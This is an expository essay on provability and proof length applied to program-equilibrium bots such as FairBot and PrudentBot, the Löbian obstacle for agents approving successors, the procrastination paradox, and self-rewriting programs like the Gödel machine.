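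Monroe's standard example of an expensive extension uses the Busy Beaver number BB(k), the largest number of steps taken by any k-state Turing machine that halts when started on a blank tape. For some k, a k-state machine searches for a contradiction in T and halts only if it finds one. If this machine is still running after BB(k) steps, it will never halt. An axiom that gives the exact value of BB(k) therefore implies that T is consistent, given a weak base theory with exponentiation. Monroe proves that if any true extension of a sound theory S is expensive for S, then so is the base theory with the exact value of BB(k), for every large enough k. Whether every such S has an expensive extension is still open.

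### Unlimited proofs and weaker axioms

A theory can also avoid Gödel's second theorem without limiting the length of proofs. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, studies theories with an axiom that amounts to "I am consistent". More exactly, it is the sentence that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms and this sentence itself. We can write such an axiom for PA, but adding it makes PA inconsistent, because the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory of that strength can do that.

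To keep the axiom from causing a contradiction, Willard weakens the arithmetic. In PA, every number has a successor and any two numbers have a sum and a product. His theories can express x + y = z and x × y = z as relations between three numbers, but they don't assume in every case that a suitable z exists. How much they can assume depends on the type of proof that the consistency axiom is about:

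- For ordinary proofs, the axiom is safe in some theories that don't assume even that every number has a successor. A result by Pudlák and Robert Solovay shows that natural theories with this assumption can't prove their own consistency in the ordinary sense.
- For semantic tableaux, a proof method without the rule that takes A and "if A then B" to B, some theories can assume both successors and sums. Natural theories that assume products as well can't prove their own consistency even for tableaux.

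Assumptions about which numbers exist matter because Gödel's argument turns one proof into a longer one. If A has a proof, condition D3 requires another proof that verifies the first, and this second proof usually has a much larger code number. Multiplying a number by itself roughly doubles its number of digits, while adding it to itself adds only one binary digit. Roughly speaking, a theory that can't prove that large enough numbers exist can't prove that the longer proof exists, so the argument fails.

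According to Willard, many of these theories can still prove every theorem of PA of the form "all numbers have property P", where a calculation can check P for any given number, once sums and products are rewritten as relations. He compares the consistency axiom to an "instinctive" faith and concedes that it falls short of a full proof. A theory that assumes its own consistency gives a doubter no new reason to trust it, and showing that one of Willard's theories is consistent still requires an argument from outside that theory.

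## Programs whose choice depends on a failed search for a proof

Consistency proofs also matter in games between programs, because one program's action can depend on the failure of another program's search for a proof. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and anyone can check that proof. If it finds none, it defects, and an opponent can predict the defection only by showing that no such proof exists.

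PA can never prove that an unlimited proof search fails, because a proof that even one sentence is unprovable in PA is also a proof of PA's consistency. So PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against any opponent, including DefectBot.

A search limited to k symbols ends, so if it fails, T can prove that it fails by checking every string of at most k symbols. If T had a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, it would also have a proof of q within k symbols. A proof of ¬□_k q in L symbols can therefore be extended, with only a few more symbols, to a proof of Con_T(n) for some n slightly below k. By Friedman's lower bound, L is at least about k^ε. If T can also refute q in a few symbols, then a k-symbol proof of q would give a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols, which T can rule out with a proof of polynomial length. For such a q, the shortest proof that the search fails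 is about as long as the shortest proof of Con_T(k).

Duclaux and colleagues show that T cannot always prove within k symbols that a k-symbol search has failed. Their AntiBot searches for a proof in T, of at most k symbols, that it defects against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, and T would have proved something false. Since T is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. The sentence "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. This sentence plays the same role as Friedman's δ(k), which is equivalent to its own unprovability within k symbols.

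### How PrudentBot checks its opponent

PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The second requirement leads it to defect against CooperateBot, which earns it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues prove that it needs a check of this kind. In their framework, an agent that considers only what its opponent does against the agent itself will cooperate with CooperateBot if PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that both opponents cooperate with the agent, so the agent can't tell them apart.

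The unbounded PrudentBot uses PA+1 for the DefectBot check. Let p be "PrudentBot cooperates with its copy" and d be "PrudentBot defects against DefectBot". From the code, PA proves

p ↔ (□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → d)).

The last part means that PA+1 proves d, which it does the same way it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify this proof, so the equivalence reduces to p ↔ □p, and Löb's theorem gives p. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, the last part would be □d, which is false because d is equivalent to the consistency of PA. PrudentBot would then defect against both FairBot and its own copy.

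Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. One way to build it is to keep a single theory T and give the DefectBot check a larger budget. PrudentBot then searches up to k symbols for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and up to K symbols for a proof that it defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is FairBot_k, the DefectBot check needs a proof that a k-symbol search fails, and the possible proofs of this differ greatly in length.

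| Method of proof | Growth with k | At k = 100, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| T checks every string | exponential | about 10^170 strings, with 50 symbols in the alphabet |
| T defines truth for short formulas | polynomial | 10^4 symbols if the length grows as k², 10^10 if as k⁵ |
| T plus an axiom that T is consistent | a multiple of lg k | 7 binary digits for writing k |

The constants matter a lot at k = 100, since the truth definitions alone would take far more than 100 symbols. But doubling k squares the number of strings, while only multiplying k² by 4. A bounded PrudentBot can therefore use either stronger axioms, as the unbounded one does, or the same axioms with longer proofs.

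FairBot_k has only k symbols to prove that PrudentBot cooperates, but it can manage even when PrudentBot needs a longer proof, because FairBot_k needs only a short proof that the long one exists. T can prove that it exists for all k at once. If FairBot_k's search against DefectBot fails, T can prove this by checking every string. If the search succeeds, T has proved both that DefectBot cooperates and that it defects, so T proves everything, including that FairBot_k defects. Either way, PrudentBot's DefectBot check succeeds, provided K is a large enough exponential function of k. For a particular k, the argument takes a fixed number of symbols plus a small multiple of lg k. PrudentBot's code also stays short if it gives K as a formula instead of writing out its digits.

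Let p(k) be the statement that PrudentBot and FairBot_k cooperate with each other. If p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, then for large k each program finds a proof that the other cooperates. T proves this and also proves that the DefectBot check succeeds, so it proves □_{k/2} p(k) → p(k) for all large k. By the bounded Löb theorem, the two programs cooperate for all k above some threshold. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, since a PrudentBot defects against DefectBot once its k-symbol search fails. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot defects at every budget, because a sound theory can't prove the false sentence that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot.

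This argument uses an exponential K. A polynomial K is enough if T can also verify, for every k, that Pudlák's method produces the required proof, as finitely axiomatised sequential theories can. Whether K is exponential or polynomial, a blind search through strings of up to K symbols would take even longer than FairBot's search, so a practical PrudentBot would need a way to choose which proofs to try first.

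Duclaux and colleagues construct a PrudentBot that uses the same budget k for both checks. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended. When it plays FairBot_k or a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if T can prove within k symbols that the relevant k-symbol search fails, and both defect if T can't. Nobody knows whether T can. The paper remarks that bounded programs can increase their budget but can't move to a stronger proof system. This applies to the paper's own framework, in which every program uses the same proof system. A PrudentBot that used a stronger theory for the DefectBot check could keep the budget k, as the last row of the table indicates.

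### Cooperation as the default

CupodBot reverses FairBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it. CupodBot_k searches only proofs of at most k symbols. If T is sound, CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates, but it can be exploited. Critch and colleagues point out that CupodBot_10 cooperates with DefectBot, because ten symbols aren't enough to prove that DefectBot defects.

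The regress argument that wrongly predicts defection between two FairBots predicts cooperation between two CupodBots, since cooperation is their default. In fact they defect. Let q be "CupodBot defects against its copy". A proof of q makes both copies defect, so PA proves □q → q, and by Löb's theorem it proves q. For the bounded version, let q(k) be the same sentence about CupodBot_k. The code gives

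T ⊢ ∀k (□_k q(k) → q(k)),

and the bounded theorem implies that CupodBot_k defects against its copy for all k above some threshold. Below the threshold, the copies may cooperate, and CupodBot_10 certainly does. More computing power therefore makes both of them worse off.

When CupodBot plays against a copy of itself, Löb's theorem supplies a proof that leads it to defect, so its default of cooperating has no effect. Many readers had expected it to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot, because it never exploits anyone. Critch and colleagues apply this result to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. If such institutions open their records to each other, each might become confident that the other will defect, and so defect itself. The paper suggests that they adopt a policy like FairBot's before becoming transparent.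 The theorem doesn't establish how often real institutions reason this way, but it shows that a prediction of defection can be self-fulfilling in a single encounter, without any earlier betrayal.

### FairBot against CupodBot

When FairBot plays CupodBot, FairBot needs a proof that CupodBot's search fails, and CupodBot needs a proof that FairBot's search fails. For the unbounded programs, we can calculate the outcome. Let a be "FairBot cooperates with CupodBot" and b be "CupodBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves a ↔ □b and b ↔ ¬□¬a, and then each of these lines:

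1. a ↔ □¬□¬a, by substituting for b.
2. □¬□¬a → □¬□⊥, because if any sentence is unprovable, PA is consistent.
3. □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which is Gödel's second theorem carried out inside PA.
4. □⊥ → □¬□¬a, because an inconsistent theory proves everything.
5. a ↔ □⊥, from lines 1 to 4.
6. b ↔ ¬□⊥, because line 5 makes □¬a equivalent to □¬□⊥, and so to □⊥.

PA is consistent, so a is false and b is true. Both searches fail, so FairBot defects by default and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0. PA can't prove that either program takes its default action, but PA+1 can prove that both do. A fixed-point theorem that Barasz and colleagues use guarantees that equations like these have only one solution, up to provable equivalence.

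Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for FairBot_k and CupodBot_k when k is large, but left the problem open. The calculation above fails at line 3, since a consistent theory can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length. If T could prove within k symbols that CupodBot_k's search fails, FairBot_k would find the proof and both would cooperate. Both would defect if T could instead prove within k symbols that FairBot_k's search fails, because CupodBot_k would find that proof.

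Duclaux and colleagues work out the result of the match without determining how long such proofs are. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot_k's code, including in the sentence it tries to prove, gives CupodBot_k. The same exchange turns "CupodBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" into "FairBot_k defects against CupodBot_k". FairBot_k searches for a proof of the first sentence and CupodBot_k for a proof of the second. If the exchange also turns every proof into another proof of the same length, either both searches succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because FairBot_k would then cooperate although T had proved that it defects. So both fail, FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates.

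Critch and colleagues had considered an argument from symmetry, but saw that it was incomplete because the proof checker doesn't treat the two actions alike. If the theory represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, for example, a proof about one action might be a symbol longer than the corresponding proof about the other. One might then fit within k symbols when the other doesn't. Duclaux and colleagues design their theory S to prevent this:

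- S has a separate constant for each action. An axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. S also includes this axiom with the constants exchanged, so that the exchange always turns axioms into axioms.
- The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts as one. Exchanging the constants therefore leaves the length unchanged.
- The name of a program inside a sentence contains the action constants. An ordinary code number would stay the same after the exchange, so a sentence about FairBot would still be about FairBot. Instead, S names both programs by the smaller of their two code numbers, with instructions for where to put each action. Exchanging the constants turns FairBot's name into CupodBot's.

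With these provisions, a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions against each other. If S is sound, FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The result holds for every k, whereas the results that rely on Löb's theorem require k to be large enough. It depends on the theory's exact symmetry and on the equal budgets.

The outcome changes if one budget is much larger than the other. Suppose FairBot can search proofs of up to m symbols and CupodBot only proofs of up to n. A proof that FairBot defects would show that an m-symbol search fails, so by Friedman's bound it needs at least about m^ε symbols. If this is more than n, CupodBot can't find such a proof, so it cooperates. T can prove that CupodBot cooperates by checking every string of up to n symbols. If m is large enough for FairBot to find this proof, FairBot also cooperates. By the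 same reasoning, a CupodBot with a much larger budget than FairBot proves that FairBot defects, and then defects too.

| Budgets | FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| both unlimited | defects | cooperates |
| equal | defects | cooperates |
| FairBot's much larger | cooperates | cooperates |
| CupodBot's much larger | defects | defects |

### Proving that an equal search fails

Symmetry doesn't settle every match of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues consider all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with its own copy, and leave nine undecided. One of the nine is FairBot_k against CupodTrollBot_k, which searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot_k, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. FairBot_k has different code, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot_k cooperates. But FairBot_k cooperates only if it can prove this, which requires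 proving that a k-symbol search for a proof of a false sentence fails. If the shortest such proof has at most k symbols, both programs cooperate. If it is longer, FairBot_k defects and CupodTrollBot_k still cooperates.

So the match depends on whether S can prove, within k symbols, that a particular false sentence has no proof of k symbols or fewer. The AntiBot result doesn't settle this, because the sentence AntiBot tries to prove is true. Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot_k does find its proof, S can prove its own consistency up to a given length with a proof of almost exactly that length. Specifically, S can prove in k + O((lg k)²) symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction of up to k − O(lg k) symbols.

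The known bounds on proof length are too far apart to tell whether FairBot_k cooperates. For theories such as PA, the shortest proof of Con_T(k) has at least k^ε symbols and at most a polynomial number. If these bounds were √k and k², for example, then for a budget of a million symbols the shortest proof could have anywhere from 1,000 to 10^12. Finitely axiomatised theories with the C-rule have sharper bounds, k/log² k and a multiple of k, but these still allow both outcomes, since FairBot_k would cooperate if the shortest proof took k/2 symbols and defect if it took 2k. The answer might therefore depend on details of the proof system that rarely matter to logicians. These details matter here only when the budgets are close, because a FairBot with a sufficiently larger budget than CupodTrollBot's will find the proof.

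Critch and colleagues left open another of the nine matches, between CupodBot_k and CIMCIC_k. CIMCIC_k cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. If it finds that proof, both cooperate. If it doesn't, but CupodBot_k proves that CIMCIC_k defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CupodBot_k cooperates and CIMCIC_k defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that either search could succeed only if S had an equally short proof of its own consistency up to about k symbols. The symmetry doesn't help here because CIMCIC isn't CupodBot's mirror image.

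A failed search causes no such difficulty when neither program has to prove that the search failed. Critch and colleagues' list of open problems also included FairBot_k against IndignationBot_k, with IndignationBot called DIMCID. IndignationBot_k defects against every opponent when k is large, so FairBot_k finds no proof that IndignationBot_k will cooperate, and defects by default. Duclaux and colleagues point out that IndignationBot's behaviour also contradicts the answer to an exercise in Critch and colleagues' paper, where DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, unlike in Critch's earlier blog posts.

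For the undecided matches, Duclaux and colleagues assume that no proof of failure fits within the budget, and then repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption. In one simulation, they start with 1,000 random mixtures of eight programs, and within each mixture the programs that earn more become more common. The two undecided matches are FairBot against each of two programs that simulate how their opponents treat DefectBot. If no proof fits, all 1,000 populations end in full cooperation. If the proofs fit, both undecided matches become cooperative, but only 959 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still at full defection when the simulation stops.

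## An agent that must trust a chain of successors

FairBot only has to prove that its opponent will cooperate. An agent that builds a successor to take over its work has to prove much more, because it must know in advance that anything the successor decides to do will be acceptable. A program that rewrites its own code has the same problem, since the rewritten program is its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 manuscript, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Agents "tile" if each can approve a successor that follows the same rules, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

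### The Löbian obstacle

Let M₁ be an agent with a goal G. It reasons in a theory T and performs an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. Its successor M₂ follows the same rule. From M₂'s code, M₁ knows that for every action b,

M₂ does b → □(M₂ does b → G).

Suppose M₁ also knows that M₂ will do something. To conclude that G will come about, M₁ has to get from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G":

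□(M₂ does b → G) → (M₂ does b → G).

This is an instance of reflection, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves that b leads to G. M₁ can therefore approve M₂ only if M₁ itself justifies each of M₂'s possible actions. That defeats the purpose of building a successor, especially one that might find plans M₁ hasn't thought of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

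The problem arises even if the second machine only proves theorems. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines an assistant that searches for proofs in T and alerts its owner when it has proved a sentence A that would permit some action. The owner knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, but the alert establishes only that A is provable in T (□A). To act, the owner has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed. The owner has the same problem with its own predictions, because it might have a short proof that A is provable when the proof of A is too long to write out.

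A reasoner can avoid part of the problem by not knowing its own code. A truthful machine that can do arithmetic and reflect on itself cannot know both that it is truthful and what its code is. But *Self-referential theories* (2020) recounts Carlson's proof of Reinhardt's conjecture that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which. It knows this through infinitely many axioms instead of a single one. This is little help to an agent that designs its successor, because it knows the successor's code.

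### A countdown of axioms

M₁ can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, an agent that uses PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) can trust one that uses PA if the goal has a suitable form. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives the example of the goal "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable, a finite calculation can check whether it is still intact at any given time, so the goal is that every such check succeeds.

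Suppose PA proves the false statement "if M₂ does b, the world is never destroyed". Then M₂ does b and the world is destroyed at some particular time. PA could prove both facts by calculation, so PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 can formalize this argument and proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that if PA proves this statement about b, the statement is true. For other goals, M₁'s theory may need axioms stating that M₂'s theory is sound, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

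Each successor's theory is weaker than its predecessor's. An agent that uses PA+5 can approve one that uses PA+4, which can approve one that uses PA+3, and so on. The fifth successor uses PA and can't approve another agent that uses PA. Later agents can also prove less, so they can't justify some actions that their predecessors could. Faster computers don't lengthen the chain, because its length depends on the axioms. The designers could start from PA+1000, but they would have to trust that theory themselves, and the chain would still end.

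### The price of trust under a proof budget

The agents can all keep the same axioms if they limit the length of the proofs they accept. If M₂ accepts only proofs of at most n symbols, M₁ needs reflection only for proofs up to that length. Theories such as PA can prove this bounded reflection with proofs of length polynomial in n, by defining truth for short formulas.

For a single theorem, this is hardly better than checking M₂'s proof, which also takes more steps as n grows. But one argument covers everything M₂ could prove within its budget, including plans M₁ hasn't considered. For formulas that express NP properties, Pudlák puts reflection up to length n into a single sentence, from which the cases for particular formulas follow by much shorter proofs. M₁ also doesn't have to examine M₂'s successor separately, because it already trusts M₂'s proof that the successor is acceptable.

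This example assumes that certifying a budget of n takes 10n symbols. If M₁ can write proofs of up to 10^12 symbols, M₂'s budget can be at most 10^11, the next successor's at most 10^10, and so on. The chain ends with the twelfth successor, which has a budget of one symbol. If useful proofs take at least a million symbols, the sixth successor is the last useful one. Each extra generation requires a starting budget ten times as large.

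| Cost of certifying a budget of n | Largest budgets of successive successors, starting from 10^12 |
|---|---|
| n² | 10^6, then 1,000, about 32, about 6 and about 2 |
| 10n | 10^11, 10^10 and so on, down to 1 for the twelfth |
| 2n | 5 × 10^11 and so on, down to about 2 for the thirty-ninth |
| n | 10^12 for every successor |
| n/10 | 10^13, 10^14 and so on, without end |

If trusting a successor with a budget of n symbols takes n² symbols, M₁ would need a budget of 10^4096 symbols for its twelfth successor to have even ten. The chain can continue indefinitely if trusting each successor takes at most n symbols.

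We can't tell from the known bounds which row is closest to the truth. The sharpest bounds place the length of the shortest proof of consistency up to n between the order of n/log² n and some constant multiple of n. Whether the budgets shrink depends on whether that multiple is above or below 1. Reflection implies consistency, so its proof must be at least as long, and might be longer. If we ignore constants, the lower bound doesn't rule out an agent with a budget of 10^12 approving a successor with a budget of up to about 2.6 × 10^15. For PA, the known upper bound is only polynomial, so the first row is also possible.

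The lower bound also limits what an agent can do with a short proof that a very long proof exists. If A has a proof of 10^100 symbols, a general reflection principle that covers it would take about 10^95 symbols to prove, again ignoring constants, so the agent would need some other way to prove A.

The length of the proofs an agent needs to trust a copy of itself can also depend on how its theory lists its axioms. Pudlák's conjecture implies that for any theory S, there is a consistent theory U such that S has no polynomial-length proofs that U is consistent up to n. Now add to S a separate axiom for every number N, stating that N doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in U. S could already prove each of these by calculation, so the new theory has exactly the same theorems. But it has no polynomial-length proofs of its own consistency up to n. If U had a contradiction, S could confirm this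 by calculation, which would contradict one of the new axioms. A short proof that the new theory has no short contradiction would therefore also give a short proof that U has none. If the conjecture is true, two agents could prove the same theorems but need proofs of very different lengths to trust copies of themselves.

In every row of the table, M₁ approves a budget known in advance. A single proof of reflection covering every n would prove full reflection, which Löb's theorem rules out. M₁ therefore can't use this method to approve a successor that will keep buying memory and searching for longer proofs without a stated limit. Knowing that T proves each bounded case doesn't help, because Weaver proves that no consistent theory of the usual kind can always infer the general statement from "every case is provable".

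### Leaving the button to someone else

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an infinite sequence of consistent theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ... in which each theory proves that the next one is sound. A chain of agents using these theories could continue forever, with each agent approving its successor, but such agents can fail at a very simple task.

Suppose that one agent acts at each step, and the goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. Agent n uses theory Tₙ. It leaves the button alone if Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. Tₙ can reason as follows:

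1. Agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press it.
2. If it has such a proof, a later agent will press the button, because Tₙ₊₁ is sound.
3. Either way, someone after agent n presses the button.

So agent n leaves the button alone. Every agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. This is the procrastination paradox. Each agent has a valid proof that someone else will press the button, but the conclusion is always false.

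The theories are therefore consistent but unsound, and choosing different theories would not help. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. In such a model someone presses the button, but at a nonstandard step, which no actual agent reaches.

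A deadline removes the contradiction between the proofs and the outcome. Suppose there are three agents. The first two follow the same rule, and the third, which acts at the deadline, presses the button.

- Agent 3 presses the button because its code tells it to.
- Agent 2 reads agent 3's code, proves that agent 3 will press the button, and leaves it alone.
- Agent 1 can prove the same thing and also leaves it alone.

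Agents 1 and 2 now believe something true and achieve the goal, but they still procrastinate. If the deadline were at step 10^100, the first agent could prove in a few hundred symbols plus a fixed overhead that the last agent will press the button, and every agent before the last would wait. Waiting is harmless if the chain can't fail, but with a 1% chance of a breakdown between one step and the next, the three-step chain would succeed about 98% of the time and a thousand-step chain about 0.004% of the time. An agent that took this risk into account would press the button at once.

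A proof budget has a similar effect even without a deadline. Suppose every agent uses the same theory T and searches for proofs of at most k symbols. Agent n looks for a proof of "some agent after agent n presses the button", which is a different sentence for each n. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are fewer than 50^(k+1) strings of at most k symbols, and each can prove at most one of these sentences. So fewer than 50^(k+1) agents can find the proof they are looking for, and all the others press the button.

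T can prove this too, with one argument that covers every k and n. Adapting the argument to a particular agent adds only a small multiple of lg k and lg n to its length. For large k, the early agents therefore find a proof that someone will press the button later, so they do not press it. Someone does press it later, but only once the step numbers are too long for this argument to fit within the budget. With a budget of a million symbols, that could mean a step number with tens of thousands of digits. The limit on proof length guarantees that someone presses the button, but the press may come too late to be useful.

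### Yablo's endless list

In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo published a paradox about an endless list of sentences, each of which calls all the later ones untrue:

- S₁: for every k > 1, Sₖ is untrue.
- S₂: for every k > 2, Sₖ is untrue.
- S₃: for every k > 3, Sₖ is untrue, and so on.

Suppose some Sₙ is true. Then every later sentence is untrue, including Sₙ₊₁. But all the sentences after Sₙ₊₁ are also untrue, which is what Sₙ₊₁ says, so Sₙ₊₁ is true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence on the list is true. But then all the sentences after S₁ are untrue, so S₁ is true, which is again a contradiction.

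If the list stops after three sentences, the paradox disappears. S₃ is true because there are no later sentences to check. S₁ and S₂ are untrue because S₃ comes later and is true. Likewise, in a list of any finite length, only the last sentence is true.

The three agents with a deadline follow this pattern, with pressing the button in place of being true. The endless versions differ because the agents rely on proofs. If agent n pressed the button exactly when no later agent would in fact press it, the agents would form Yablo's list and no outcome would be possible. An agent that relies on proofs can be wrong about what later agents will do, so it is possible for everyone to wait.

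Nonstandard numbers appear here too. Let Y(n) stand for "Sₙ is true", and add to PA a separate axiom for each ordinary number n:

Y(n) ↔ for every k > n, ¬Y(k).

These axioms are consistent. A proof can use only finitely many of them, and we can satisfy those by making Y true of just one number, larger than any they mention. In a model of all the axioms, Y can be true of a single nonstandard number, just as the button is pressed at a nonstandard step. If we instead add one axiom stating that the equivalence holds for every n, Yablo's argument works and the theory is inconsistent. As with bounded reflection, a theory can prove every instance without proving the general statement.

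### Trust without full reflection

The procrastination theorem applies to agents that trust everything their successors prove. Fallenstein's note describes an endless chain with more limited trust, in which all the theories are sound, assuming that ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, is consistent. The theory Tₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

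Tₙ can prove by a direct check that the number n doesn't code such a proof, and therefore that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The check takes little computation, since even a billion has only 30 binary digits. As with PA and PA+1, consistency is enough for goals like not destroying the world, so agents with such goals can approve successors forever.

Each theory refers to the next, so it isn't obvious that they are consistent. Suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then has a false condition, so Tₙ has the same theorems as PA. Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and T₀ to PA+n, which are all consistent. This argument can be formalized in ZFC, so ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Now suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. Then ZFC proves that T₀ is inconsistent, and therefore that ZFC is consistent,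 so by Gödel's theorem ZFC is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and it follows that the later theories are as well.

If ZFC had a contradiction, the chain would end after finitely many steps. As far as anyone knows it has none, so the chain never ends. The theories get weaker, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove its own consistency. But from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. PA can't prove the general statement that every Tₙ proves the next theory consistent, because if it could, T₀ would be inconsistent.

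The sound chain avoids the procrastination paradox because its limited trust doesn't cover the claim "someone will press the button". A consistent successor could prove this claim even if nobody ever presses the button, since no finite calculation would show that the proof was wrong. Adding a deadline, as in "someone will press the button by step 100", lets a calculation settle the claim, so consistency is enough to rule out a false proof.

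Weaver's approach changes what an agent must prove before it acts. In the simplest version, proving □A permits whatever proving A permits, which is enough for the theorem-proving assistant. This version fails if the agent proves "A or □A" but can't prove either part, even though a proof of either would permit the action. Deleting the boxes would be unsafe. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that it is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1", but deleting the provability claims leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

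Weaver instead adds a predicate for being assertible, which roughly means having a perfect rational justification. The main rules are:

- If A, then A is assertible. There is no rule that leads back from "A is assertible" to A.
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when every A(n) is.
- The other axioms of the system are all assertible.

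The logic is intuitionistic in that it doesn't assume "A or not A" for sentences that contain the new predicate. By going through any proof line by line, the system can show that all its theorems are assertible. It can even prove that its consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system can't go on to prove that it is consistent.

The agent may then act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. From "A or □A" it can conclude that A is assertible, because A and □A each imply this. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. The agent can't prove this guarantee for itself, and its designers still have to trust the arithmetic. If they started from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, for example, the system would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

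Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because M₁ has to approve all of M₂'s decisions at once. If M₂ acts when it can prove that G will be assertible, M₁ can prove only that "G is assertible" will be assertible, one level further from G. Each agent therefore needs a looser standard than its successor. If M₁ accepts twelve levels, M₂ accepts eleven, and the chain again has twelve successors. To keep the chain from ending, Weaver names the numbers of levels κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, and adds axioms stating that each is one more than the next. No ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms, but any finite selection can be satisfied by starting from a large enough number, so the axioms are consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and suspects that any solution that lets the successors act will be nonstandard in some way.

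The alternative is to let the second machine think but not act, which turns the problem back into the one about the assistant. For a machine that rewrites itself, Weaver suggests this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

One contributor to LessWrong argued that none of this is necessary, because any agent that acts on proofs already behaves as if its logic were sound and could extend the same confidence to other agents' proofs. Another objected that adding a belief in a logic's soundness to that logic produces a stronger system. An agent with the stronger system can trust agents that use the original logic alone, but not agents that also hold the belief, so it still can't trust its equals. The first contributor replied that a subordinate that only supplies proofs doesn't need the belief. That answers the objection for Weaver's assistant, but the obstacle remains for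 a successor that has to approve its own successors, because it does need the belief.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change as soon as it has proved that the change is useful. Fallenstein and Nate Soares argued in a 2014 paper on self-reference in self-improving agents that the Löbian obstacle applies to it. Suppose a Gödel machine would by default become a second machine, but it considers becoming a slightly different version of that machine, with a modified proof searcher. It has to prove that the modified version would do at least as well as the second machine. But the modified version will make further changes whenever it finds proofs that they are useful, so the original machine has to establish that those proofs can be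 trusted. Weaver's limit on what the program may rewrite would avoid this, but the program could then no longer change its proof searcher.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, drops the proof requirement. It modifies a coding agent's own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of versions to modify further. Testing a program doesn't require the tester to prove anything about its own soundness, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle.

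Tests give much weaker assurance about a long chain of changes than about a single change. Suppose a method has produced 1,000 changes in a row without a serious fault. If the trials are independent, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no faults. The next 1,000 changes would then have only a 5% chance of being free of serious faults. To be confident about a million changes, we would need a failure rate well below one in a million, and establishing that takes several million trials. Even then, later versions might face situations unlike the ones in the tests.

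Reasoning with probabilities is an option between proof and testing. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way, but he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility approve such successors, for several versions of updateless decision theory.

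## Predicting a program within a time limit

Besides proving what a program will do, we can run it or calculate its behaviour in some other way. The relevant limit is then on running time rather than proof length.

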